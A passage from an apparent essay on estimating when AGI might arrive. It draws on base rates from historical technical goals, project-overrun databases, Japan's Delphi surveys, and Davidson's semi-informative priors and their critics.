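| 8 | Moon landing | Reached | 11 | 92% × 10/11 = 83% |
| 10 | Fifth Generation; simulated human brain | Abandoned | 10 | 83% |
| 13 | Human genome | Reached | 8 | 83% × 7/8 = 73% |
| 15 | Nuclear aircraft | Abandoned | 7 | 73% |
| 26 | Protein structure prediction | Reached | 6 | 73% × 5/6 = 61% |
| 32 | Quantum computing | Open | 5 | 61% |
| 40 | Computer chess champion | Reached | 4 | 61% × 3/4 = 46% |
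| 55 | Cure for cancer | Open | 3 | 46% |
| 62 | Total artificial heart | Open | 2 | 46% |
| 75 | Fusion power | Open | 1 | 46% |

An estimated 54% of goals like these are reached within 40 years, which is much less encouraging than an average of 18 years.

This version treats abandonment only as the end of observation. When the Air Force's nuclear bomber drops out at 15 years, the calculation assumes it would have had the same prospects as the six goals that people kept pursuing. Its prospects were probably worse, since governments tend to give up on the goals that look worst, so the 54% is probably too high.

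The alternative is to assume that an abandoned goal would never have been reached. The three abandoned goals then stay in the count as unreached, and only quantum computing drops out before year 40. The fractions become 11/12, 10/11, 9/10, 8/9 and 6/7. Their product is 57%, the share of goals still unreached after 40 years, so people reach 43% by then. That estimate is probably too low, because somebody else may reach an abandoned goal later, as Google did with the Fifth Generation's machine translation.

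Both figures also depend partly on the choice of 40 years, because the chess goal was met at exactly that point. Within 39 years, the estimates are 39% and 33%. The curve moves in large jumps because there are only five successes.

### What happens when a case changes

Several of the dates and labels in the table could reasonably be different. Here are the 40-year estimates after some changes, each made separately unless noted.

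| Change | If abandonment only ends observation | If abandoned means never |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 43% |
| Start the bomb in 1933, so it takes 12 years | 55% | 43% |
| Start proteins in 1972, so they take 48 years | 42% | 34% |
| Both of these start dates | 43% | 34% |
| Count the genome as finished in 2022, after 32 years | 55% | 43% |
| Count the Fifth Generation as reached after 34 years | 62% | 52% |
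| Add the Soviet Moon landing and the Strategic Defense Initiative, abandoned after 10 years | 53% | 37% |

The two earlier start dates are the ones that match a 1956 start for AGI. Using the earlier date for proteins matters a lot, because it pushes one of only five successes past the 40-year cutoff. The bomb still falls well within 40 years, so its earlier date hardly matters. The corrected genome date makes little difference at 40 years, but it cuts the 20-year estimate from 27% to 17% under the first treatment.

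Even if the dates were beyond dispute, twelve cases would be a very small sample. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for the margin of error, gives a 95% range of about 20% to 90% around the 54%. The formula is also meant for cases drawn at random, which these certainly weren't.

The last row of the table bears on survivorship bias, which arises here because we mainly see famous programs. The Soviet lunar program and the Strategic Defense Initiative are well-documented failures that were still easy to leave out, and there must be many more that nobody wrote a history of. Under the first treatment, adding quick failures scarcely changes the estimate, because they leave the sample before most of the successes occur. If abandoned programs are instead counted as never succeeding, each one lowers the estimate. A forecaster who uses the first treatment can therefore add dozens of forgotten failures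 and wrongly conclude that they don't matter.

Kaplan–Meier corrects for goals that are unfinished. It can't correct for goals that are missing from the list.

Fame also biases the sample toward delay. Fusion, cancer and the artificial heart are in it partly because they are famous for being late. The sample has no success that took more than 40 years, though such successes exist. Joseph Weber set out to detect gravitational waves around 1960, and physicists managed it in 2015. Adding that one case would bring the share of goals reached within 55 years to 61% under the first treatment.

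### A goal that is already 70

Counting from 1956, AGI has been a goal for 70 years. A forecaster therefore needs to know what happens to goals that are still unreached after 70 years, rather than how many goals people reach in the first 40.

The twelve cases provide almost no evidence about the yearly chance of success for a goal more than 70 years old. Only fusion power is that old, and it has gone five years past 70 without success. If the true chance at that age were 45% a year, five failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. A chance of zero also fits the record. So we can't tell from this sample whether such a goal will probably be achieved within two years or never will be.

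The flat end of the curve is weak evidence that old goals get stuck. The share unreached stays at 46% from year 40 to year 75, but that stretch is based on only three goals, with a combined 72 years of effort after their fortieth year, and people remember all three for being stuck.

### Thousands of ordinary projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues at Oxford have spent decades collecting records of projects' planned costs and schedules. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives recent totals from Alexander Budzier, who works on the data. Of more than 22,000 projects in 126 countries, half came in on or under budget. Only 8% were on budget and on time, and about 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

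The delays are smaller than these totals might suggest. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, compared types of project. It measured the time from the decision to build until the project began operating. Its averages convert directly into slippage ratios.

| Type of project | Number in sample | Average slippage ratio | Share finished late |
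|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 191 | 1.65 | 93% |
| Rail | 308 | 1.48 | 80% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 1.42 | 80% |
| Coal, oil and gas power | 124 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Roads | 963 | 1.20 | 71% |
| Solar power | 39 | 1.00 | 22% |

Computer chess had a ratio of about 4, and the desert race for driverless cars had a ratio of about 2.5. Delays of that size are unusual among ordinary projects. About a fifth of the nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) took more than twice as long as planned.

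Practice doesn't seem to have helped dam builders much. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that average overruns had stayed about the same for 60 years. They blame optimism and politics, since honest mistakes should have included overestimates as well as underestimates, and should have shrunk as builders learned.

Cost overruns are more extreme than delays. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 computing projects from companies and US government agencies. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the average was 1.8 times the expected cost because a few projects had huge overruns. The worst was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

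Among projects that cost more than twice their budget, the ratio of actual to planned cost roughly followed a power law, in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. By the fitted formula, the chance that one of these projects will exceed some higher ratio *x* is (*x*/2)<sup>−1.3</sup>. About one in 20 of them would therefore cost more than 20 times the plan, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the real extremes were a little worse than the formula predicts.

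They attribute this pattern to dependencies between the parts of a computer system. A fault in one part forces changes in others, which can cause further faults. A simulation of these chain reactions produced a similar pattern. They also found power laws in the delays of the projects for which they had dates, although among nuclear projects the extremes of delay are milder than the extremes of cost.

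Adding a fixed margin to a plan works badly when a few projects overrun far more than the rest. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business review of a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that 18% of computing projects overran by more than 50%, and that the average overrun among them was 447%. An extra 50% in the budget would have covered most projects but fallen far short, on average, for the rest. A forecast based on such data needs a range with a long upper end, because a few extreme overruns have a large effect on the average.

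Projects with fixed deadlines usually go over budget instead. The Olympics have a fixed opening date, and Tokyo's postponement during the pandemic was their first delay. Yet *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) advises prospective hosts to consider whether the Games would still be worth having at four times the cost. The Manhattan Project looks similar, since it overran its budget far more than its schedule.

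These databases have their own survivorship bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects because few organizations track the final costs of projects they cancel. Only 29 of the 367 firms they asked provided data, presumably those with better records. So the figures describe how late and expensive finished projects were, but contain almost no information about how many projects were never finished.

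The main difference between an engineering project and a scientific goal is that the project starts with a known method. When a government decides to build a dam, everybody knows that dams can be built, and the schedule starts after engineers have finished a design. AGI may not have reached the comparable point yet. Project data can suggest how late a lab's next data center will be, but they can't establish whether a method for building AGI exists.

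Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) describes uniqueness bias, the tendency of managers to see their projects as unique, and reports that managers who do so perform significantly worse than others. Budzier considers "this project is unique" the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout. The warning has less force for AGI than for a railway, because hundreds of railways have been built and no AGI has. But a lab that sets a date for AGI is still running a large computing project with many interdependent parts, so it would be odd to expect its outcomes to vary less than those of a payroll system project.

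### Japan's lists of future technologies

Japan has come closer than anyone else to keeping a list of technical goals written down before their outcomes were known. About every five years since 1971, its government has surveyed experts on when various technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. The survey uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, which usually brings their opinions closer together. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that expert panels reviewed the first five surveys, which had between 644 and 1,149 topics each, and judged about 70% of the topics realized.

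Most of the topics counted in that figure were only partly realized. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), separates fully realized topics from partly realized ones in checks made around 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
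| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 experts were 68% right if partly realized topics count, and 10% right if they don't. One of their topics was AI that mimics the brain's thought process, which they expected in 2017. The panel judged it partly realized by the end of 2009, which was a generous assessment.

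The fall in full successes may reflect a change in topics rather than worse forecasting by the experts. The later surveys had a larger share of topics about understanding something or about its widespread use, and the panels often marked widespread use as partial because it depends on society as well as technology.

The first check also chose its topics in a way that raised the score. NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that now runs the surveys, assessed 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. It included the topics due by 1991, but seems to have included later ones only if they had already come true. However, a newer and broader check gave a similar result. 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) found that about 70% of 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s had come true at least in part, even though an earlier panel had judged 147 of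 them unrealized.

Yokoo found that more time turned partial successes into full ones but made little difference to the remaining 30%. Either those goals need much longer than a few decades, or people stopped wanting them. Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle overall. Cost was often the obstacle in energy, transport and space, while in communications another technology had often met the need first. An international telephone-based data network, for instance, lost out to alternatives. This is weak but useful evidence about old goals, and it is consistent with the flat end of the Kaplan–Meier curve without relying on three famous slow cases.

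Experts kept pushing back their forecasts for some goals. In 1977 they expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993, which was 16 years away. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel, which was still 15 to 19 years away. Other goals arrived earlier than expected. Of the topics that experts had expected to take more than 20 years, 20% to 30% had at least partly come true when the forecasts were checked at 20 years. In a survey published in 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from adult cells in 2015, but Dolly the sheep was announced just after they answered.

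Nobody can run Kaplan–Meier, the natural method here, on all these topics, because the panels often couldn't say in which year something had come true. For the same reason, they didn't compare expected and actual dates, so the surveys give success rates at certain ages but no slippage ratios.

Unlike the project databases, the Delphi lists include things that nobody knew how to make, which is a great advantage. They are still a lenient comparison for AGI. Experts chose topics they thought might arrive within 30 years, many topics were modest (such as a better solar cell), and a topic didn't need a funded program.

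### Scoring old predictions

The other large source of evidence is published forecasts that were later scored. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight judges rate them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the judges rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and that a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The judges rated the forecast of pervasive computer use in business very well and the forecast of human hibernation very badly.

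Kahn and Wiener said that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected roughly that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He allows that they may have meant something weaker. But they also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations with chances of up to about 83%, so they must have considered the first list more likely than that.

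Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them from 0 for false to 1 for true. A technology counted if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. The average score was 0.76.

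There are reasons not to take that as a 76% success rate for technical goals. Kott and Perconti dropped the vaguest predictions and removed qualifications, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". A few of the forecasts said that a weapon would *not* exist, which is often easier to get right. They also scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline. They didn't count technologies that arrived unpredicted, which they acknowledge is a serious gap.

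The rule for counting a forecast as a success may matter more than any of this. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a technology forecast to arrive in 20 years had to arrive between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti counted anything that arrived by 2020 as a success, however early. Forecasters can evidently be quite good at predicting which technologies will arrive but poor at predicting when, which is what people want to know about AGI.

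Older forecasts scored about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it checked had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other forecasters.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in this kind of record and was mostly disappointed. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and there was seldom a simple method to compare their forecasts with, so a high score might only mean that the predictions were easy. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it is unclear whether that makes the forecast true.

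A list of 100 inventions also differs from a single scientific goal like AGI because its author can pad the list with inventions already in development.

Forecasts about computing tended to do better than forecasts about other technologies. In Albright's scoring, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications came true, against fewer than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's assessment, forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technology and 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so people could extend the trend. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to trust forecasts about AI more than forecasts about fusion. The successful predictions were mostly about what cheaper computers would be used for, and Simon's failed forecast for 1985 was also about computers.

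## Turning a base rate into a yearly chance of AGI

Suppose a forecaster concludes from past cases that people reach about a third of goals like AGI within 40 years. She can't get the chance of AGI next year from that rate alone, because researchers have already tried for 70 years without success. She needs a rule that combines the base rate with those years of failure.

The best-known rule of this kind is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson instead asks about an event that has not happened in any year so far.

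We can treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Laplace's starting assumption is that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which averages to 1/(*n* + 1) over all possible values of *p*. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that *n* failures are followed by another, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore 1/(*n* + 2).

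Counting from 1956, AI researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule put the chance for 2021 at 1/66. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is the product of the chances of failure in each of the 16 years from 2021. That product is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

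### Why 20% is too high

With no failures yet, the rule gives a chance of 1/2. Somebody who used it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Herbert Simon's optimistic forecast in 1965 allowed twenty years.

The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

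Both problems arise because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever is being tried. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived already. But in 1956, before anyone had failed, people already had good reason to doubt that AGI would arrive within a year, because ambitious research projects seldom succeed that quickly.

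### A lower starting point

Davidson's solution is easiest to follow with imaginary trials. Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure, before the real ones. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then the number of successes divided by the number of trials, with imaginary trials included in both counts.

Davidson lets both imaginary numbers vary. Say there are *v* virtual successes and *w* virtual failures. The first-trial probability is *v*/(*v* + *w*). Call this 1/*N*, so that *v* + *w* = *Nv*. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is *v*/(*Nv* + *n*), which simplifies to:

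1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. A larger *N* means the goal looked harder before anyone tried. A larger *v* means the forecaster holds her first estimate more firmly, so each failure lowers it less.

Davidson mostly uses *v* = 1, which makes the arithmetic simple. The chance of failure in the next year is then (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying over the next *m* years, the terms cancel as before, and the chance of no success in any of them is:

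(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

His central estimate uses *N* = 300. At the end of 2020, with *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the chance of no AGI by 2036 was 363/379, so the chance of AGI was 4.2%. If AGI by his definition hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, *n* is 70 and *m* is 10, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 2.6%.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | Chance in 2027 alone | Years from 2026 to reach even odds |
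|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 1.4% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 0.83% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 0.59% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.27% | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.93% | 0.09% | 1,069 |

The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes almost entirely from the shorter window. Six more years of failure reduced the yearly chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. A forecaster looking 16 years ahead from the end of 2026, to 2042, would still get 4.2%.

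With this method, the length of a trial makes little difference, because the forecaster chooses *N* to suit it. If she thinks AGI had a 25% chance of arriving in its first century, she needs an *N* of about 300 for yearly trials or about 3,600 for monthly ones, and her forecasts are practically the same either way.

(The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast. Epoch AI gives Davidson's best guess for it as 4%, but that is roughly his chance of AGI by 2036. The first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.33%.)

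### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson drew on four reference classes. He derived a conservative yearly chance of AGI of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from the class that includes his eleven successes. He thinks a figure below 1/3000 would be hard to defend. He got about 1/170 from mathematical conjectures.

The other two classes only set upper limits. One consists of the ten or so transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. Because Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 successes among them in ten years, he puts the first-trial probability below 1/100. That limit roughly follows if people have pursued the ten for about as long as AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 64 failures, each would have a 5.8% chance of success in the next decade, which gives about 0.6 expected successes in total. If he expects fewer than 0.25 successes, the limit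 drops to about 1/300.

The last class is developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind, so these assumptions limit its first-trial probability to 1/130. He admits that history may contain no development on AGI's scale, which would leave no examples from which to calculate a rate.

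From all this he takes a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He calls each argument fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

The twelve cases analyzed with the Kaplan–Meier method suggest a higher figure. With the start dates that best match 1956 for AGI, the estimated chance of success within 40 years was 43% or 34%, depending on how abandoned goals are counted. With one virtual success, that chance equals 40/(*N* + 39), so *N* is about 54 or 79. The chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 would then be 7.5% or 6.3%.

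Japan's Delphi surveys give a wider range. Panels judged that 10% to 28% of the topics had been fully realized after about 20 years, which implies an *N* between 52 and 181. Even allowing for the surveys' modest topics and the twelve hand-picked cases, a first-trial probability of 1/100 looks at least as defensible as 1/300, and 1/1000 looks rather low.

### Why the other inputs matter less

Suppose a traveler arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began by thinking that rain was as likely as not on any given day, her estimate drops from 1/2 to 1/12. If she began at 1/50, it only drops to 1/60, because she expected ten dry days. Similarly, somebody who thought AGI had a 1 in 300 chance each year would not be very surprised by 70 years without it. The start date and the number of virtual successes only affect how much they learn from those years, so neither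 changes their estimate much.

When *v* = 1, the formula adds *N* and *n*, so starting the clock earlier has the same effect as choosing a larger *N*. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 makes little difference when *N* is 300 because it removes only 44 failures.

Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. To compare values, he asks how much someone who starts with a yearly estimate of 1/100 should lower it after a run of failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 years of failure would cut the estimate to 1/600. He thinks this is far too much, since 50 failures in a row are quite likely when the yearly chance is 1/100. With ten virtual successes, 100 years of failure would only lower the estimate to 1/110. He considers this too little, because a run that long would happen only 37% of the time if the true chance were 1/100.

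Using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the chance by 2036 from 2.6% to 2.2% if *N* is 300, and from 5.6% to 3.9% if it is 100. These figures overstate the difference, because a forecaster who is fairly sure about the chance of success in the first century will choose a smaller *N* when she uses fewer virtual successes, and the two changes partly cancel.

### Combining several models

Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%, about twice the 4.2% from counting each year as a trial. It is higher because it also draws on counting trials by growth in research, which gave a central estimate of about 8%, and by growth in computation, which gave about 15%.

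He didn't just average the models, because the failure to build AGI is also evidence about which model is right. He argues for this with the example of a button that might make a sound. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, and a 50% chance that it makes one half the time, so he gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. If he never revises his view of the button, he'll give every later press 25% too, and the chance of at least one sound in the first three presses comes to 58%. But that chance can't be above 50% if there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound. Alex should become more confident that it never will each time it stays silent.

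The same applies to first-trial probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weights should have shifted to about 7%, 36% and 56%, because AGI would probably have arrived by then if 1/10 were right. She would then give AGI a 5.4% chance of arriving by 2036, compared with 9.5% if she had left the weights alone.

Davidson accounts for the possibility that AGI can't be built by adding a model in which the chance of AGI is zero every year. In his central estimate, this model has an initial weight of 10%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that weight rises to only 12% by the end of 2026, and including the model lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 2.3%.

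Including the hypothesis that AGI is impossible has a much larger effect under Laplace's rule. If that hypothesis starts at 20%, its probability passes 90% by 2020, because Laplace's rule assigned a very high probability to AGI arriving by then. The chance of AGI by 2036 then falls below 2%. Lowering the first-trial probability from Laplace's 1/2 to 1/100 raises that chance to 6.3%.

| | Low | Central | High |
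|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on counting years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on counting research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on counting computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

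Davidson set the weights by intuition, and these estimates date from the start of 2021. He calculated that the central figure would fall to 4.6% if there was no AGI by the end of 2025. In a later exchange, he put it at about 4% if there was none by the end of 2028. His inputs therefore imply a little over 4% at the end of 2026, though they include his old forecasts of how fast research and computation would grow.

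### If AGI needs several parts

A model with a constant yearly chance is flawed because AGI was much less likely in 1957 than in 1997. In 1957, researchers still had too much to do first. Davidson tried to correct this by assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, planning and social skills, each with its own first-trial probability.

If AGI requires two parts, each needs about a 50% chance within a century to keep the overall chance at 25%, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each part then has a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of having both within ten years is only 0.8%, which seems more sensible than the original model's 3.2%.

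But the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred parts it reaches 6.9%. If the total for the century stays the same, the chance removed from the early years must be added to later years. For the ten years from the end of 2026, two parts give 3.4% instead of 2.6%.

The result assumes that the forecaster knows only that at least one part is missing. If the forecaster knew that particular parts were missing and that they were independent of one another, the chance would be much lower. Even with the generous estimates from Laplace's rule, three such parts that had each failed for 64 years would have only a 0.8% chance of all arriving by 2036. However, this model treats the last three parts as no easier than before even if researchers have completed the other 997 of 1,000. A single method has improved many AI abilities together, which is a reason to doubt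 that the parts are so independent.

Davidson also tried a version in which the parts must be completed in a fixed order. This keeps the yearly chance low for longer, but after about 50 years it is within a factor of two of the simple model's. Again, he assumes that nobody knows how many steps remain.

### The Pareto argument

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) made a related argument eight years earlier in *Predicting AGI*. They forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work was left, rather than when AGI would arrive, and compared that point to an airplane starting to taxi toward the runway. Levin and Maas's runway is a similar idea.

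They proposed a Pareto distribution, a form of power law, for the waiting time. If something has already taken *T* years, the chance that it will take more than *t* years in total (for *t* > *T*) is (*T*/*t*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* sets how quickly the chance falls as *t* grows.

One justification, based on units, is that a forecaster who knows only the elapsed time has no other length of time to compare the wait with, so only the ratio of *t* to *T* can matter. Another, from Laplace, assumes that the event has a constant but unknown rate and that every rate is equally likely at the start. Averaging over the rates then gives a chance proportional to 1/*t* of waiting longer than *t*, which is a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1. There is also a connection with stable distributions, which describe the totals of many independent random amounts and have power-law tails when those amounts vary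 wildly.

Applying this to AGI itself at the end of 2026, with *a* = 1, would give a chance of 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years, almost the same as Laplace's 12.3%. The chance would reach 50% after another 70 years. In the same way, Turchi jokes that a fusion reactor is always as many years away as have passed since the research began.

A Pareto distribution puts more of the chance of AGI in the near future than a bell curve with the same median does, and balances this with a long tail. *New Paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, reports that the practical conclusion is to put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than the bell curve would suggest.

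Davidson objects that we know more than how much time has elapsed. With *a* = 1, a goal that has gone one year without success has a 50% chance of being reached in the next year, and one that has gone 30 years has a 50% chance in the next 30. He finds that unreasonable for something as ambitious as AGI, like guessing that a month-old building will stand for only another month. His own model turns into a Pareto distribution once the failures greatly outnumber *N*. But 70 failures is still small next to an *N* of 300, so for now the two approaches differ by a factor of almost five.

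### What the critics said

Davidson's report had three outside reviews. In one, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained that the assumptions were scattered throughout the report, whereas a good mathematical paper lets readers find them in the introduction. The published version has a table of the main inputs near the beginning and an online tool for changing them. These help, but the most important input, the first-trial probability, still depends on arguments in four separate documents.

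The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the figures were too precise, and they and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. Halpern compared a coin known to be fair with one whose bias is completely unknown. Both get a 50% chance of heads, but the second figure is much less secure. When Davidson averages his models into 8%, he loses that distinction. (Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions.)

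This can change decisions. In reply, Davidson gave the example of choosing whether to invest in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted models, one predicts that AGI is near and four predict that it is far off. The average value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so a person who maximizes the average doesn't invest. Halpern prefers a rule that limits regret. The most a person can regret investing is 1, and the most she can regret not investing is 2, so this rule favors investing.

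Davidson accepted the point and left it for later work. The virtual successes reflect how firmly a forecaster holds each estimate, but the final 8% doesn't show this. Anyone using the result for a decision should probably consider the 1% to 18% range alongside it.

Halpern also worried about possibilities that no model included, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to AGI. Davidson agreed that the report probably misses some considerations like these, and said it should count as only one perspective.

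Some criticism came from the other direction. In the comments under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule against the idea that the first trial needs a special, lower probability. He made three points:

- The researchers at Dartmouth were extremely optimistic, so a high chance in the first year might not have seemed absurd.
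- The length of a trial stops mattering after a while.
- Davidson may be counting the same evidence twice, because people know that AGI is hard partly from having failed to build it.

The first point is weak because the Dartmouth proposal predicted only a significant advance in one summer, which is much less than AGI. Davidson replied that the optimism was some reason to raise the first-trial probability, but not to as high as 50%.

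Sempere is right that the length of a trial now makes little difference. From the end of 2026, Laplace's rule gives 12.3% by 2036 with yearly trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that the difference disappears only after so much time has passed that the rule would have given a high probability of AGI arriving already. So trial length is a poor reason to distrust the rule's current answer, though it does cast doubt on the rule's assumptions.

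The charge of double counting is the most serious. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labor. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too low. Nobody can now choose a first-trial probability as if it were 1956, which is another reason to take 1/100 seriously.

Sempere also raised the possibility that the lack of AGI so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because if early AGI would have killed everyone, nobody would be around to notice. The effect would be small at Davidson's central estimate, where ignoring all 70 failures raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance rises from 5.6% to 9.2%.

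### Does it matter that research isn't a series of trials?

The most fundamental objection is to treating each year as a trial with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so the chance changes as they go. Halpern argued that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate the chance after each one.

Davidson's two partial answers are to start counting later, when success had become conceivable, or to use the model with several parts. In his main answer, in Appendix 12 of his report, he sets the trials aside. With one virtual success, the chance in 1956 that AGI would arrive in year *n* was roughly *w*/(*w* + *n*)², where *w* is *N* − 1. A forecaster can use this curve to state directly how long she thinks AGI will take, without assuming any trials. The curve starts at about 1/*N*, falls to a quarter of that by the time the cumulative chance of success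 reaches 50%, and has a long tail.

Davidson argues that using another reasonable curve would change the result by no more than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard AGI looked, how much she learns from failure and how fast the inputs grow. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his curve gives a 4.2% chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036. If failures never lower the yearly chance, the result is 5.2%, and a flat curve gives 5.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figures are 8.9%, 15% and 16%, which are only just within the factor of two.

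He doesn't claim to have proved this. He tested only a few alternatives and lists a dozen or so that he didn't examine. His curve also can't represent a belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive by a particular date, because its long tail would force most of the probability into the first few years.

Still, a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about the first-trial probability. Raising that probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 makes AGI by 2036 six times as likely, so a forecaster with limited time would do better to look for more past cases than to refine the curve.

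## Counting effort instead of years

The calendar-year model gives 1957 and 2027 the same weight, although far fewer people worked on AI in 1957 and a dollar then bought about a hundred-billionth of the computation it bought in 2020. A forecaster can account for these differences by counting effort instead of years.

### How growth shortens the wait

Suppose AGI needs *W* more years of work at today's level of effort. If effort never grows, the wait is *W* years. If effort grows at a steady rate *g*, then *t* years from now it will be e<sup>*gt*</sup> times today's level, and the total work done by then will be (e<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1)/*g*. Setting this total equal to *W* and solving for *t* gives:

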